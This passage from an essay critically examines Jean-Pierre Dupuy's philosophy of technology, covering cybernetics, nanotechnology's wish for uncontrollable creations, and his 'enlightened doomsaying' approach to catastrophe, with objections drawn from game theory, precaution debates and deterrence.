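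Muniesa extends the argument to generative AI. He suggests that models produce false statements, which the industry calls "hallucinations", because the system has not made the society it draws on trivial enough. This is more a metaphor than an explanation. A simpler account is that a model trained to produce plausible text can still do so when it lacks the relevant fact. If Muniesa were right, training on more uniform material should make a model more reliable, but he offers no evidence that it does.

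Chavalarias ends by returning to Illich, suggesting that mass surveillance is approaching the threshold of counterproductivity. He cites a 2013 White House panel's finding that one American data-collection programme had not been essential to preventing attacks. This is evidence of waste, but to show counterproductivity he would need evidence that collecting more data had made people less safe, for example by giving investigators too many false leads to follow.

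### Technology as fate

Dupuy used the conjecture in his 2002 book on catastrophe to explain why technology seems to develop by itself. Philosophers such as Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) and Hans Jonas (1903–1993) had described modern technology as a force that people no longer direct. Dupuy agrees that it looks that way, but seeks the cause in how people react to one another. *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, Childs's review of the 2023 English translation, describes people imitating one another until technology becomes "self-fulfilling" and creates whole worlds cut off from reality. Dupuy also draws on economists, including John Maynard Keynes, who described investors trying to guess what other investors would expect.

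The competition between video formats in the 1980s, which is not Dupuy's example, shows how this could work. Shops stocked VHS tapes because most of their customers had VHS players, and customers bought VHS players because shops stocked the tapes. People guessed that others would choose VHS, and by acting on those guesses they made them correct. By the middle of the decade, though, the outcome looked like the result of technical progress to anyone who preferred the rival Betamax format.

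This is a better explanation than treating technology as an agent with a will of its own. If fate consists of people's reactions to one another, they can change it by reacting differently. Childs applies the point to climate change, where governments count on future inventions while pursuing the growth that makes those inventions necessary.

VHS won partly through imitation, but also because its developer, JVC, deliberately licensed it to other manufacturers, expecting to profit. Cleaver's objection to Illich, that a theory of industrial scale overlooks who owns the tools, applies more strongly here than it did to cars. A theory that attributes technology's momentum to everyone imitating each other can obscure the decisions made by a few firms and ministries.

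### The mind as a machine

Dupuy's history of cybernetics gave him a further explanation, concerning what engineers want. The book appeared in French in 1994 and in English in 2000 as *The Mechanization of the Mind*. It draws mainly on the proceedings of the Macy conferences, held from 1946 to 1953, where mathematicians, engineers, neurophysiologists and social scientists worked out the first version of cybernetics. Havelange (1995), in *Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Aux origines des sciences cognitives*, a long review of the French edition, called his analysis remarkably acute.

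He summarized and extended its argument in *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, an essay published in Metanexus around 2008. Dupuy argues that cybernetics aimed to show that the human mind had been a machine all along, rather than to make machines think, as people usually assume. He says that cognitive science, which grew out of cybernetics, still has this aim.

Heidegger saw cybernetics as the high point of humanism, meaning the modern belief that human beings are the masters of everything that exists. Dupuy thinks this is half right. Scientists who treat the mind as a machine can hope to repair, copy and redesign it, which is an enormous claim to mastery. But they are also reducing their own minds to objects. Dupuy compares the mind that claims mastery and the mind treated as an object to the two ends of a seesaw, one of which can rise only if the other sinks. He kept to this view, and republished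 the essay in a collection on French philosophy of technology as *Cybernetics is an antihumanism* (Dupuy, 2018).

Dupuy also found a disagreement in early cybernetics that he thinks nobody resolved. Norbert Wiener, who gave the field its name, stood for control and design, while the mathematician John von Neumann stood for complexity and self-organization, in which order arises without anyone imposing it. Someone who wants to design a self-organizing machine needs both, but the better the machine organizes itself, the less its designer decides what it will do.

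### Engineers who want to be surprised

Dupuy met the same problem again in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at scales of roughly 0.1 to 100 nanometres. He was interested in a larger programme, promoted by the American National Science Foundation in a 2002 report, in which nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were expected to merge and transform civilization. He argued that a "metaphysical research programme" lay behind it, using the philosopher Karl Popper's term for assumptions about the world that scientists cannot test but also cannot do without. Goffi (2022) places this claim at the deepest level of the dispute over nanotechnology.

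One of these assumptions is that nature works like a computer program, which engineers can rewrite. Damien Broderick, an Australian science writer, expected tiny machines designed by human minds to skip evolution's slow wandering and go straight to success. Dupuy noticed a second ambition that conflicts with this one. An engineer who wants to create something like life has to give it life's ability to produce new things, and will consider the work a success only if the result surprises him. Dupuy's main source for this ambition is Kevin Kelly, who wrote that "the power of a technology is proportional to its inherent out-of-controlness".

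Dupuy concludes from this that engineers will lose control of their creations "by design", because they now aim at non-mastery, whereas the sorcerer's apprentice lost control by mistake. He found an early version of the idea in the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote in 1958 that scientists had gone from observing nature to starting natural processes of their own, some of them irreversible.

Dupuy's evidence is thin. He calls Kelly an applied physicist, but Kelly is a journalist and a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, and Broderick is best known for science fiction. The Science Foundation's own report contradicts the claim. In a short verse that Dupuy quotes from it, cognitive scientists think of something, the "nano people" build it, the "bio people" implement it, and the information technologists "monitor and control it".

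Another of Dupuy's examples has the same difficulty. In 2003 Israeli scientists made a transistor by using DNA as a scaffold to position carbon nanotubes. One of them spoke of bringing in biology "to self-assemble an electronic device", and Dupuy seized on the odd grammar, since a thing that assembles itself should not need anyone to assemble it. He took the phrase as a sign of an ambition to harness the self-organizing powers of living things. That is a fair reading, but the scientists wanted the tubes to end up in a particular place.

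Much of nanotechnology as practised works like this. The fatty particles that carry RNA in some Covid-19 vaccines assemble themselves when manufacturers mix the ingredients. The manufacturers then check that the particles in every batch have the right size and composition, and they would discard a batch that surprised them. Synthetic biology, which tries to build living systems from parts, seems a better example for Dupuy's argument. In 2007 its leading researchers predicted that they would soon make an organism with an artificial genome, and the J. Craig Venter Institute did so in 2010. But that genome was largely copied from a known bacterium, which made it easier to tell whether the experiment had worked.

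Chemists who want a better enzyme often make thousands of random variants and keep those that do the job best, without knowing what the best ones will look like. They give up control over the enzyme's design but still decide what it must do, since they discard every variant that does something else. Only a weaker version of Dupuy's claim fits this practice, namely that engineers sometimes accept unpredictability because it gets them what they want.

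Dupuy replies that his subject is people's dreams about technology as much as the work done in laboratories. He concedes in the Metanexus essay that the technologies existed only as projects, and in some cases only as dreams, but holds that dreams already change how people see the world and themselves. He thinks the idea that DNA is a program was a bad metaphor that still had large technological consequences. This is a reasonable defence of reading popular writers, who influence funding and recruitment, but it doesn't show that engineers share those writers' taste for losing control.

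### Is an intended loss still counterproductive?

Even if Dupuy were right about engineers, his diagnosis would differ from von Foerster's conjecture. The conjecture concerns people who become too predictable to one another and whose creation only seems to escape them, whereas the engineers Dupuy describes deliberately build machines that really are unpredictable. Both situations might make people feel that technology runs by itself, but the remedies would be opposite, loosening the links between people in the first case and tightening the limits on machines in the second.

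Deliberately giving up control is also not counterproductive in itself, since an engineer who wants a surprising result and gets one has succeeded. In Dupuy's vocabulary, giving up control to get a better enzyme is a detour of production. It becomes counterproductive only if people lose more in their own ability to understand and direct things than they gain from the machine.

Dupuy comes closest to arguing this when he turns to ethics. He says new technologies increase people's responsibilities without limit while reducing their moral resources. In his view, the idea that the mind is a machine makes these technologies thinkable, but it also removes any standpoint from which to judge them. He asks in whose name people will decide how to remake themselves if human choice is only a mechanism. This has the form of counterproductivity, because the means of gaining power destroys the capacity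 to use it well.

The argument is weaker than it looks. A moral judgement could be sound even if a physical mechanism in the brain produced it, just as a calculator's sums are correct although it runs on electric circuits. Many scientists who regard the mind as a mechanism also worry about what their research may do. Dupuy's own example is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California, where biologists drew up rules for genetic engineering. He says the rules collapsed within a few years under pressure from technology and the market. But the American government issued guidelines based on them in 1976, relaxed these as many experiments proved safer than people had feared, and still applies a version today.

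A second argument owes more to Illich. Some promoters of converging technologies describe death as a problem for engineers to solve. Dupuy replies, following Illich, that a person's health includes the ability to face pain, illness and death, which people in traditional societies learned from their culture. A medicine that promises to abolish all three leads people to see them only as failures and leaves them less able to bear what it can't prevent. The argument has the same form as Illich's theory, but nobody has shown that the loss outweighs the gain, and a patient who gains ten years from treatment might reasonably accept some confusion about mortality.

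Dupuy does not conclude that research should stop. He retells a medieval Jewish tale, which he learned from Atlan, in which the prophet Jeremiah makes an artificial man, a golem. The golem points out that people who meet a stranger in the street will no longer know whether God or Jeremiah made him, and advises Jeremiah to unmake his creation. Jeremiah does so, and decides that people should seek the knowledge needed to create a man but not use it. The story leaves out the harder case that troubled Arendt, in which people start a process they cannot reverse.

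## Enlightened doomsaying: treating catastrophe as fated in order to prevent it

People have to act before an irreversible process starts. To get them to do so, Dupuy proposes that they treat a future catastrophe as fated so that they will act to prevent it, an approach he calls enlightened doomsaying. He presented a first version in March 2001 at a seminar on risk run by France's state planning commission, then set out the proposal in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), published in English in 2022 as *How to Think About Catastrophe*.

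A review in the French foresight journal *Futuribles* credits Illich with the initial inspiration for the book's claim that the industrial model of development contains the seeds of its own destruction. In *Pensar lo más cerca del apocalipsis*, an account of his intellectual path first published in 2008, Dupuy says Illich taught him to see a third threat besides natural forces and human violence, the harm people do by starting processes that turn against them. Such harm can be hard to see. After Chernobyl, nobody could attribute any particular cancer to the accident, and estimates of the deaths differed by a factor of fifty.

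Dupuy also equates Illich's critical thresholds with the tipping points of climate science, beyond which warming reinforces itself. The comparison is loose, since a tipping point is a physical property of ice or ocean currents, while Illich's threshold depends on what people can still do for themselves. Dupuy took little of his remedy, enlightened doomsaying, from Illich. He built it mainly from the work of Hans Jonas and Günther Anders, both German-born philosophers of technology, and from his own work on rational choice.

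### Knowing without believing

Dupuy starts by observing that people can know a disaster is coming and still not believe it. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he recalls Primo Levi's explanation of why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination camps until the very end. Levi quoted an old German adage that things not morally possible cannot exist. Dupuy sees the same refusal in responses to climate change. Forecasts of warming by 2100 ranged from two to six degrees, but about half of that uncertainty came from not knowing how far people would cut their emissions. He thinks it absurd to say that people fail to act because they do not know how they will act.

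Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, cite the English researcher David Fleming's principle that a community recognizes a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. This may explain the disbelief better than ideas about time do. In 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible, partly because manufacturers expected they could sell substitutes. If Fleming is right, working on solutions may do more to convince people of a danger than changing how they think about the future.

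Dupuy's next premise is that a catastrophe seems possible only once it has happened. The philosopher Henri Bergson recalled that war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible until it broke out in 1914. Afterwards people find the causes and feel that the event was bound to happen, but by then it is too late to prevent it. Dupuy concludes that people must think of the future as already fixed, with the catastrophe in it, because they will not fear something they regard as unreal. This is the weakest step in the argument, because people insure their houses and worry about cancer while knowing that the fire or illness may never come.

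### The quarrel over precaution

Governments already had a rule for acting on uncertain dangers, the precautionary principle. As a French law of 1995 states it, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay effective and proportionate measures, at an acceptable cost, against a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment. Dupuy and Grinbaum object that nobody can say which measures are proportionate to an unknown harm. They also think that the obstacle to action is disbelief, not missing knowledge as the principle assumes, and that further research sometimes makes a system look less predictable. Their logical objection is that people can apply the principle only if they know they are uncertain, and they may not know that.

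In *Penser les événements extrêmes* (2010), Dupuy calls the principle a sophisticated version of cost-benefit analysis. He and Grinbaum argue that such analysis is banal far from a tipping point, where nothing surprising happens, and meaningless close to one. They add that probability is a poor guide to blame. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, it was right to bet on black even if a white one comes out. But they think humanity is in the position of a drunk driver who skids over a pedestrian crossing and is judged far more harshly if a child happens to be there.

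The economist Olivier Godard defended the precautionary principle. In *Le principe de précaution comme norme de l'action publique* (2003), he distinguishes two interpretations current in France. French law and European doctrine call for early but proportionate action, whereas environmental groups demand proof that there is no risk, as do the media and politicians in a crisis. In *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme* (2006), he adds that precautionary measures are meant to be provisional, and finds the catastrophism of Jonas and Dupuy inconsistent.

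Godard has the stronger argument. Officials who can revise a measure do not need to know the harm exactly before they start, and Dupuy and Grinbaum's own method also relies on constant revision. Neither their method nor precaution can guard against a danger that nobody suspects. Revision comes too late if the first mistake is irreversible, but that is a reason for stricter precaution. Dupuy grants in *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying* (2013) that the principle responds to a real problem, but in *Faut-il critiquer le principe de précaution ?* he dismissed as a muddle the text that the French parliament had put into the constitution.

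### Two pictures of time

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time "occurring time". In this picture, the past is fixed and the future branches according to what people choose. A disaster they prevent is still something that could have happened. The French traffic service Bison futé treats the future this way. Its forecasts describe the jams that would form if drivers kept to their plans, so an empty road does not prove the forecasts wrong.

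In "projected time", the future is as fixed as the past, and people's reactions to its prediction help to cause it. Dupuy pictures this as a loop. The past causes the future, but the past also depends on the future in the sense that if the future were going to be different, people would have anticipated something different. Suppose a man always orders fish, and a friend who knows this has already ordered it for him. Had he been someone who preferred steak, the friend would have ordered steak. The order depends in this sense on his preference at dinner, even though that preference cannot change an order already made.

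Projected time allows only one course of events, so an event that never happens was never possible. This makes prevention hard to describe, because if people avert a catastrophe, it was impossible all along, and it is unclear what they averted.

### The prophet's problem

In the Bible, God sends Jonah to announce that Nineveh will fall in forty days. Jonah runs away, but eventually delivers the message. The inhabitants repent, God spares the city, and Jonah is furious. The prophet's name in French is Jonas, like the surname of the philosopher Hans Jonas, and Dupuy plays on this in a chapter titled "Jonah vs. Jonas" in the English translation.

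Jonas thought a prophet of doom should be content to be wrong. People make such prophecies to stop them from coming true, so it is unjust to mock alarmists when the worst does not happen: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." Programmers who fixed date faults in computers before the year 2000 were mocked in this way when little went wrong. But a false alarm and a successful warning end the same way, so no one can tell them apart by the outcome alone.

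Dupuy wants a prophet who can be both effective and right. He retells a parable by Anders in which Noah, tired of being ignored, dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that it is for their own deaths, which happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter offers to help build the ark, "so that it may become false". Noah makes the flood believable by treating it as a fact, but if he succeeds, the flood will not happen and his prophecy will be wrong.

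Dupuy's solution is to look for a fixed point, a future that still comes about after people have reacted to its announcement. His model is the French five-year plan. Its planners sought a picture of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to work towards. Firms that expected growth invested, and their investment produced growth.

Disasters are harder to forecast. Suppose people prevent a disaster whenever its announced chance is at least *T*, and otherwise it happens. Announcing a chance of *T* or more then lowers the real chance to zero, and announcing less raises it to 100 percent, so no announcement can be accurate.

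Now suppose that prevention leaves a residual chance *e* of disaster. Any forecast of at least *T* makes the real chance *e*, so a forecast can be true only if it equals *e* and *e* is at least *T*. For example, suppose people act only on forecasts of at least 5 percent. If prevention leaves a 10 percent chance, a forecast of 10 percent is correct. If prevention leaves only a 1 percent chance, no one acts on a forecast of 1 percent and the disaster happens, while a forecast of 5 percent prompts prevention but exaggerates the danger.

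The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954, for election predictions, that a true forecast always exists if people react to it gradually. But the true forecast may still be a high chance of catastrophe. If the real chance of catastrophe falls steadily from 100 percent to zero as the announced chance rises from zero to 100 percent, the only true forecast is 50 percent. A forecaster who wanted people to survive would do better to exaggerate. He could also say what will happen if they act and if they do not, which would be true in every version of the example. Dupuy's case against such ordinary warnings therefore rests entirely on his claim that people do not believe them.

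### Fate, accident and the bomb

Dupuy gives up probabilities in his own solution. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), he proposes announcing a fixed future in which the catastrophe both occurs, so that it frightens people, and does not occur, so that they keep hope. He calls this state indeterminacy, a term from quantum mechanics. He says no probability applies to it because probabilities require alternatives and a fixed future has none. The catastrophe has only a "weight", which should be as small as possible. His literary model is tragedy. Oedipus is fated to kill his father, but he does so after meeting him by accident at a crossroads.

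If the weight is a probability, it has to satisfy the same condition as *e*. A vanishingly small weight would work only on people who respond to vanishingly small chances, but Dupuy's first premise is that people ignore even disasters they know are coming. If the weight is not a probability, the condition does not apply, but then nobody can say how much weight is enough to make people act.

Nuclear deterrence is Dupuy's main example. A country that threatens to answer an attack with total destruction has little reason to carry out the threat once it has been attacked, so the threat is hard to believe. Deterrence also faces a difficulty in projected time, where an event that never happens is impossible. If deterrence works perfectly, nuclear war is therefore impossible and cannot frighten anyone.

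Dupuy answers that nuclear war has stayed real enough to deter because it has nearly happened dozens of times. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, concluded from the near misses that deterrence had failed and the world had been lucky. Dupuy thinks the near misses may have protected people from complacency. His view has some support, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban crisis. But ordinary fear of what might have happened explains their reaction just as well. Other near misses, including a Soviet false alarm in 1983, stayed secret for years, so they could not have frightened the public at the time.

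Dupuy also gave projected time a mathematical form. In 2000 he proposed a "projected equilibrium" for games, and conjectured that it always exists and is unique, and that no other outcome is better for everyone. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy proved this in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) for finite games in which players take turns, see every move and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

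In one of their examples, Peter can stop the game, which gives both players 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. In standard theory, Mary would cheat, so Peter stops. Fourny and colleagues assume instead that both players foresee the actual outcome and would have foreseen any other. If Peter had foreseen cheating, he would have stopped and Mary could not have cheated, so cheating cannot be the outcome. Peter trusts Mary, she cooperates and both get 1. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes this equilibrium as the only outcome "immune to its prediction".

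The proof gives enlightened doomsaying little support because it leaves out chance moves, and Dupuy's solution depends on an accident. *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) adds that the corresponding equilibrium does not always exist for games in normal form, where players in effect choose without seeing each other's moves.

A simple deterrence game, which is not from the paper, shows the problem with applying the same rules to deterrence. If nobody attacks, both sides get 0. If one attacks and the other yields, the attacker gets 1 and the victim gets −1. If the victim retaliates, both get −100. Retaliation cannot be the foreseen outcome, because the attacker would have foreseen it and not attacked. But once the players rule out retaliation, the attacker attacks and the victim yields. The perfect foresight that helps Peter and Mary trust each other therefore prevents deterrence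 here. That agrees with Dupuy's view that the bomb deters only if its use somehow remains part of the future.

### Nanotechnology under continuous review

Dupuy and Grinbaum turned the idea into a method for judging nanotechnology, which they called "ongoing normative assessment". They reject forecasts that treat society as an outside observer of technology, since forecasts influence what people fund or forbid. They also reject the usual alternative of listing possible scenarios, because it doesn't account for how each description affects its audience.

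Instead, scientists, officials and the public should keep forming an image of the future repulsive and credible enough to make people prevent it. The catastrophe keeps a "vanishing, but non-zero weight", and people must treat it as inevitable. They have to repeat the exercise because their reactions change the situation and sometimes the standards by which they judge it.

The assessment can cover more than physical danger. In *Les rêves de la raison* (2004), Dupuy argues that a risk requires a harm, some likelihood of it, and a group of people whose losses can be added up. A technology that changes who holds power, or blurs the line between living things and machines, may matter greatly without meeting any of these conditions. This argument is a good reason to look beyond risk assessment, but it does not depend on projected time.

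The example Dupuy and Grinbaum give does not depend on it either. In March 2004 John Stevens, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, said that a terrorist attack would inevitably get through, but that his job was to make sure it did not. Bombers killed 52 people in London the following year. His remark makes sense in occurring time, because one of many plots will probably succeed and the police can still try to stop each one.

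The method also lacks rules for who chooses the image, or what research to stop when people find it repulsive. A writer at the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, praised the method in *Nanotechnology advice from philosopher & physicist surprisingly useful*, but admitted to not having read the whole article.

### Fatalism, self-deception and servitude

People who are told that a catastrophe is fated may give up. Dupuy himself makes this complaint about the "collapsologists", French writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilization. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain around 2030 and that people could now change its course only slightly. Dupuy agrees that collapse is possible, but says these writers forget that their announcements affect what people do. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who thought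 that people certain of war help to bring it about, while people certain of peace grow careless and drift into war.

Dupuy insists that his fixed future is "necessary" rather than "certain". Some collapsologists attribute to him the idea that people have the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe if they regard it as certain, which he rejects as absurd. But he invited this misreading by giving his 2002 book a subtitle that means "when the impossible is certain" and by calling the catastrophe, with Grinbaum, "altogether inevitable". Readers have to remember that, under the same doctrine, the catastrophe will not occur if people apply the method correctly.

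Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, argues that whether catastrophism moves people to act depends partly on if they think the catastrophe lies in the future or has already begun. Defilippi (2021), in *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, proposes the Doomsday Clock as a working example of enlightened doomsaying. Atomic scientists have used it since 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself. They set it at two minutes to midnight in 1953 and moved it back to seventeen after the Cold War. But because they move the hand back when the danger recedes, the clock looks more like an ordinary warning than an announcement of fate.

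Another objection is that people who adopt a belief for its useful effects are deceiving themselves. Dupuy admits that a prophet's ruse works better if his listeners do not know about it. He replies that a group can act as its own prophet, as France did with its plan. Everyone treats the agreed future as fixed while knowing that it depends on what they do, so nobody is fooled.

This works for a plan because each firm gains by expecting what the others expect. It is less clear that this can work for fear. People who know that a predicted catastrophe is a convention may learn to discount it, just as someone who sets his watch ten minutes fast to avoid being late soon learns to subtract the ten minutes.

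René Riesel and Jaime Semprun, two radical critics of industrial society, make a political objection in *Catastrophism, disaster management and sustainable submission*. They argue that images of catastrophe make people accept servitude and even find it redemptive, and they dismiss Dupuy as a "salaried philosopher" rehashing Anders. Dupuy's book did begin in a government seminar, but that does not make it wrong. Dupuy shares their fear. Following Gorz, he warns of an "eco-fascism" imposed in the name of survival, and he doubts that nuclear power can be safe without secrecy incompatible with an open society. Still, his method has no safeguard against officials choosing the catastrophe that best suits their ministry.

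Finally, the remedy is itself a detour, a "metaphysical detour" that Dupuy's prophet takes in order to go in the right direction. People temporarily give up the idea of an open future so that they can have a better future. By Dupuy's own account of detours, the danger is that people forget they are on one, as the collapsologists, in his description, have done.

### A catastrophe without a day after

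Anders's Noah can mourn because the flood has a date. In *« Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement »* (2022), Dupuy considers disasters that drag on instead. He thinks the most likely response to climate change is adaptation, and that people may adapt to almost any misery. His example is Easter Island. The geographer Jared Diamond blamed its inhabitants for cutting down their forests. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo blamed rats and described the islanders' survival as a success, but Dupuy points out that the trees, the birds and the gods had gone.

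Slow decline is a serious problem for enlightened doomsaying, which asks people to imagine looking back after the catastrophe. A slow decline has no such moment, and people who have adapted to it may no longer see anything to regret. Dupuy is more interested in studying slow processes that end abruptly.

For these he borrows a fable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor crosses a body of water in fog, not knowing whether it is a pond or an ocean. If the sizes follow a certain kind of "fractal" distribution, in which very large waters are far more common than a bell curve would allow, then the farther he has sailed, the farther he can expect still to go. In one such distribution, a sailor who has travelled for 10 days can expect 10 more, and after 100 days he can expect another 100. He is therefore most confident of a long journey ahead just before he sights land. Dupuy conjectures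 that the fraudster Bernard Madoff felt this way as his scheme grew, and suggests that each technological success has a similar effect on optimists.

The reasoning is sound for the sailor, but Dupuy gives no evidence that the time left before a climate disaster follows such a distribution. Scientists can also measure the warming as it happens, so there is less uncertainty than in the fable.

Dupuy's last case comes from the investor Peter Thiel, whom he regards as an enlightened doomsayer. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if capitalism survives and nothing if it collapses, and the chance of survival is 10 percent. The share's expected value is $10. But an investor who thinks nothing will matter if capitalism collapses may consider only the futures in which it survives, and pay close to $100. Thiel used this reasoning to explain the great financial bubbles, including the internet boom of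 the 1990s.

Dupuy concludes that vague, unexamined catastrophism produces reckless optimism, and that people need rational catastrophism instead. But Thiel's investors should also make Dupuy cautious about his own approach, because they sense that disaster is close and respond by betting everything on the one future in which it does not happen.
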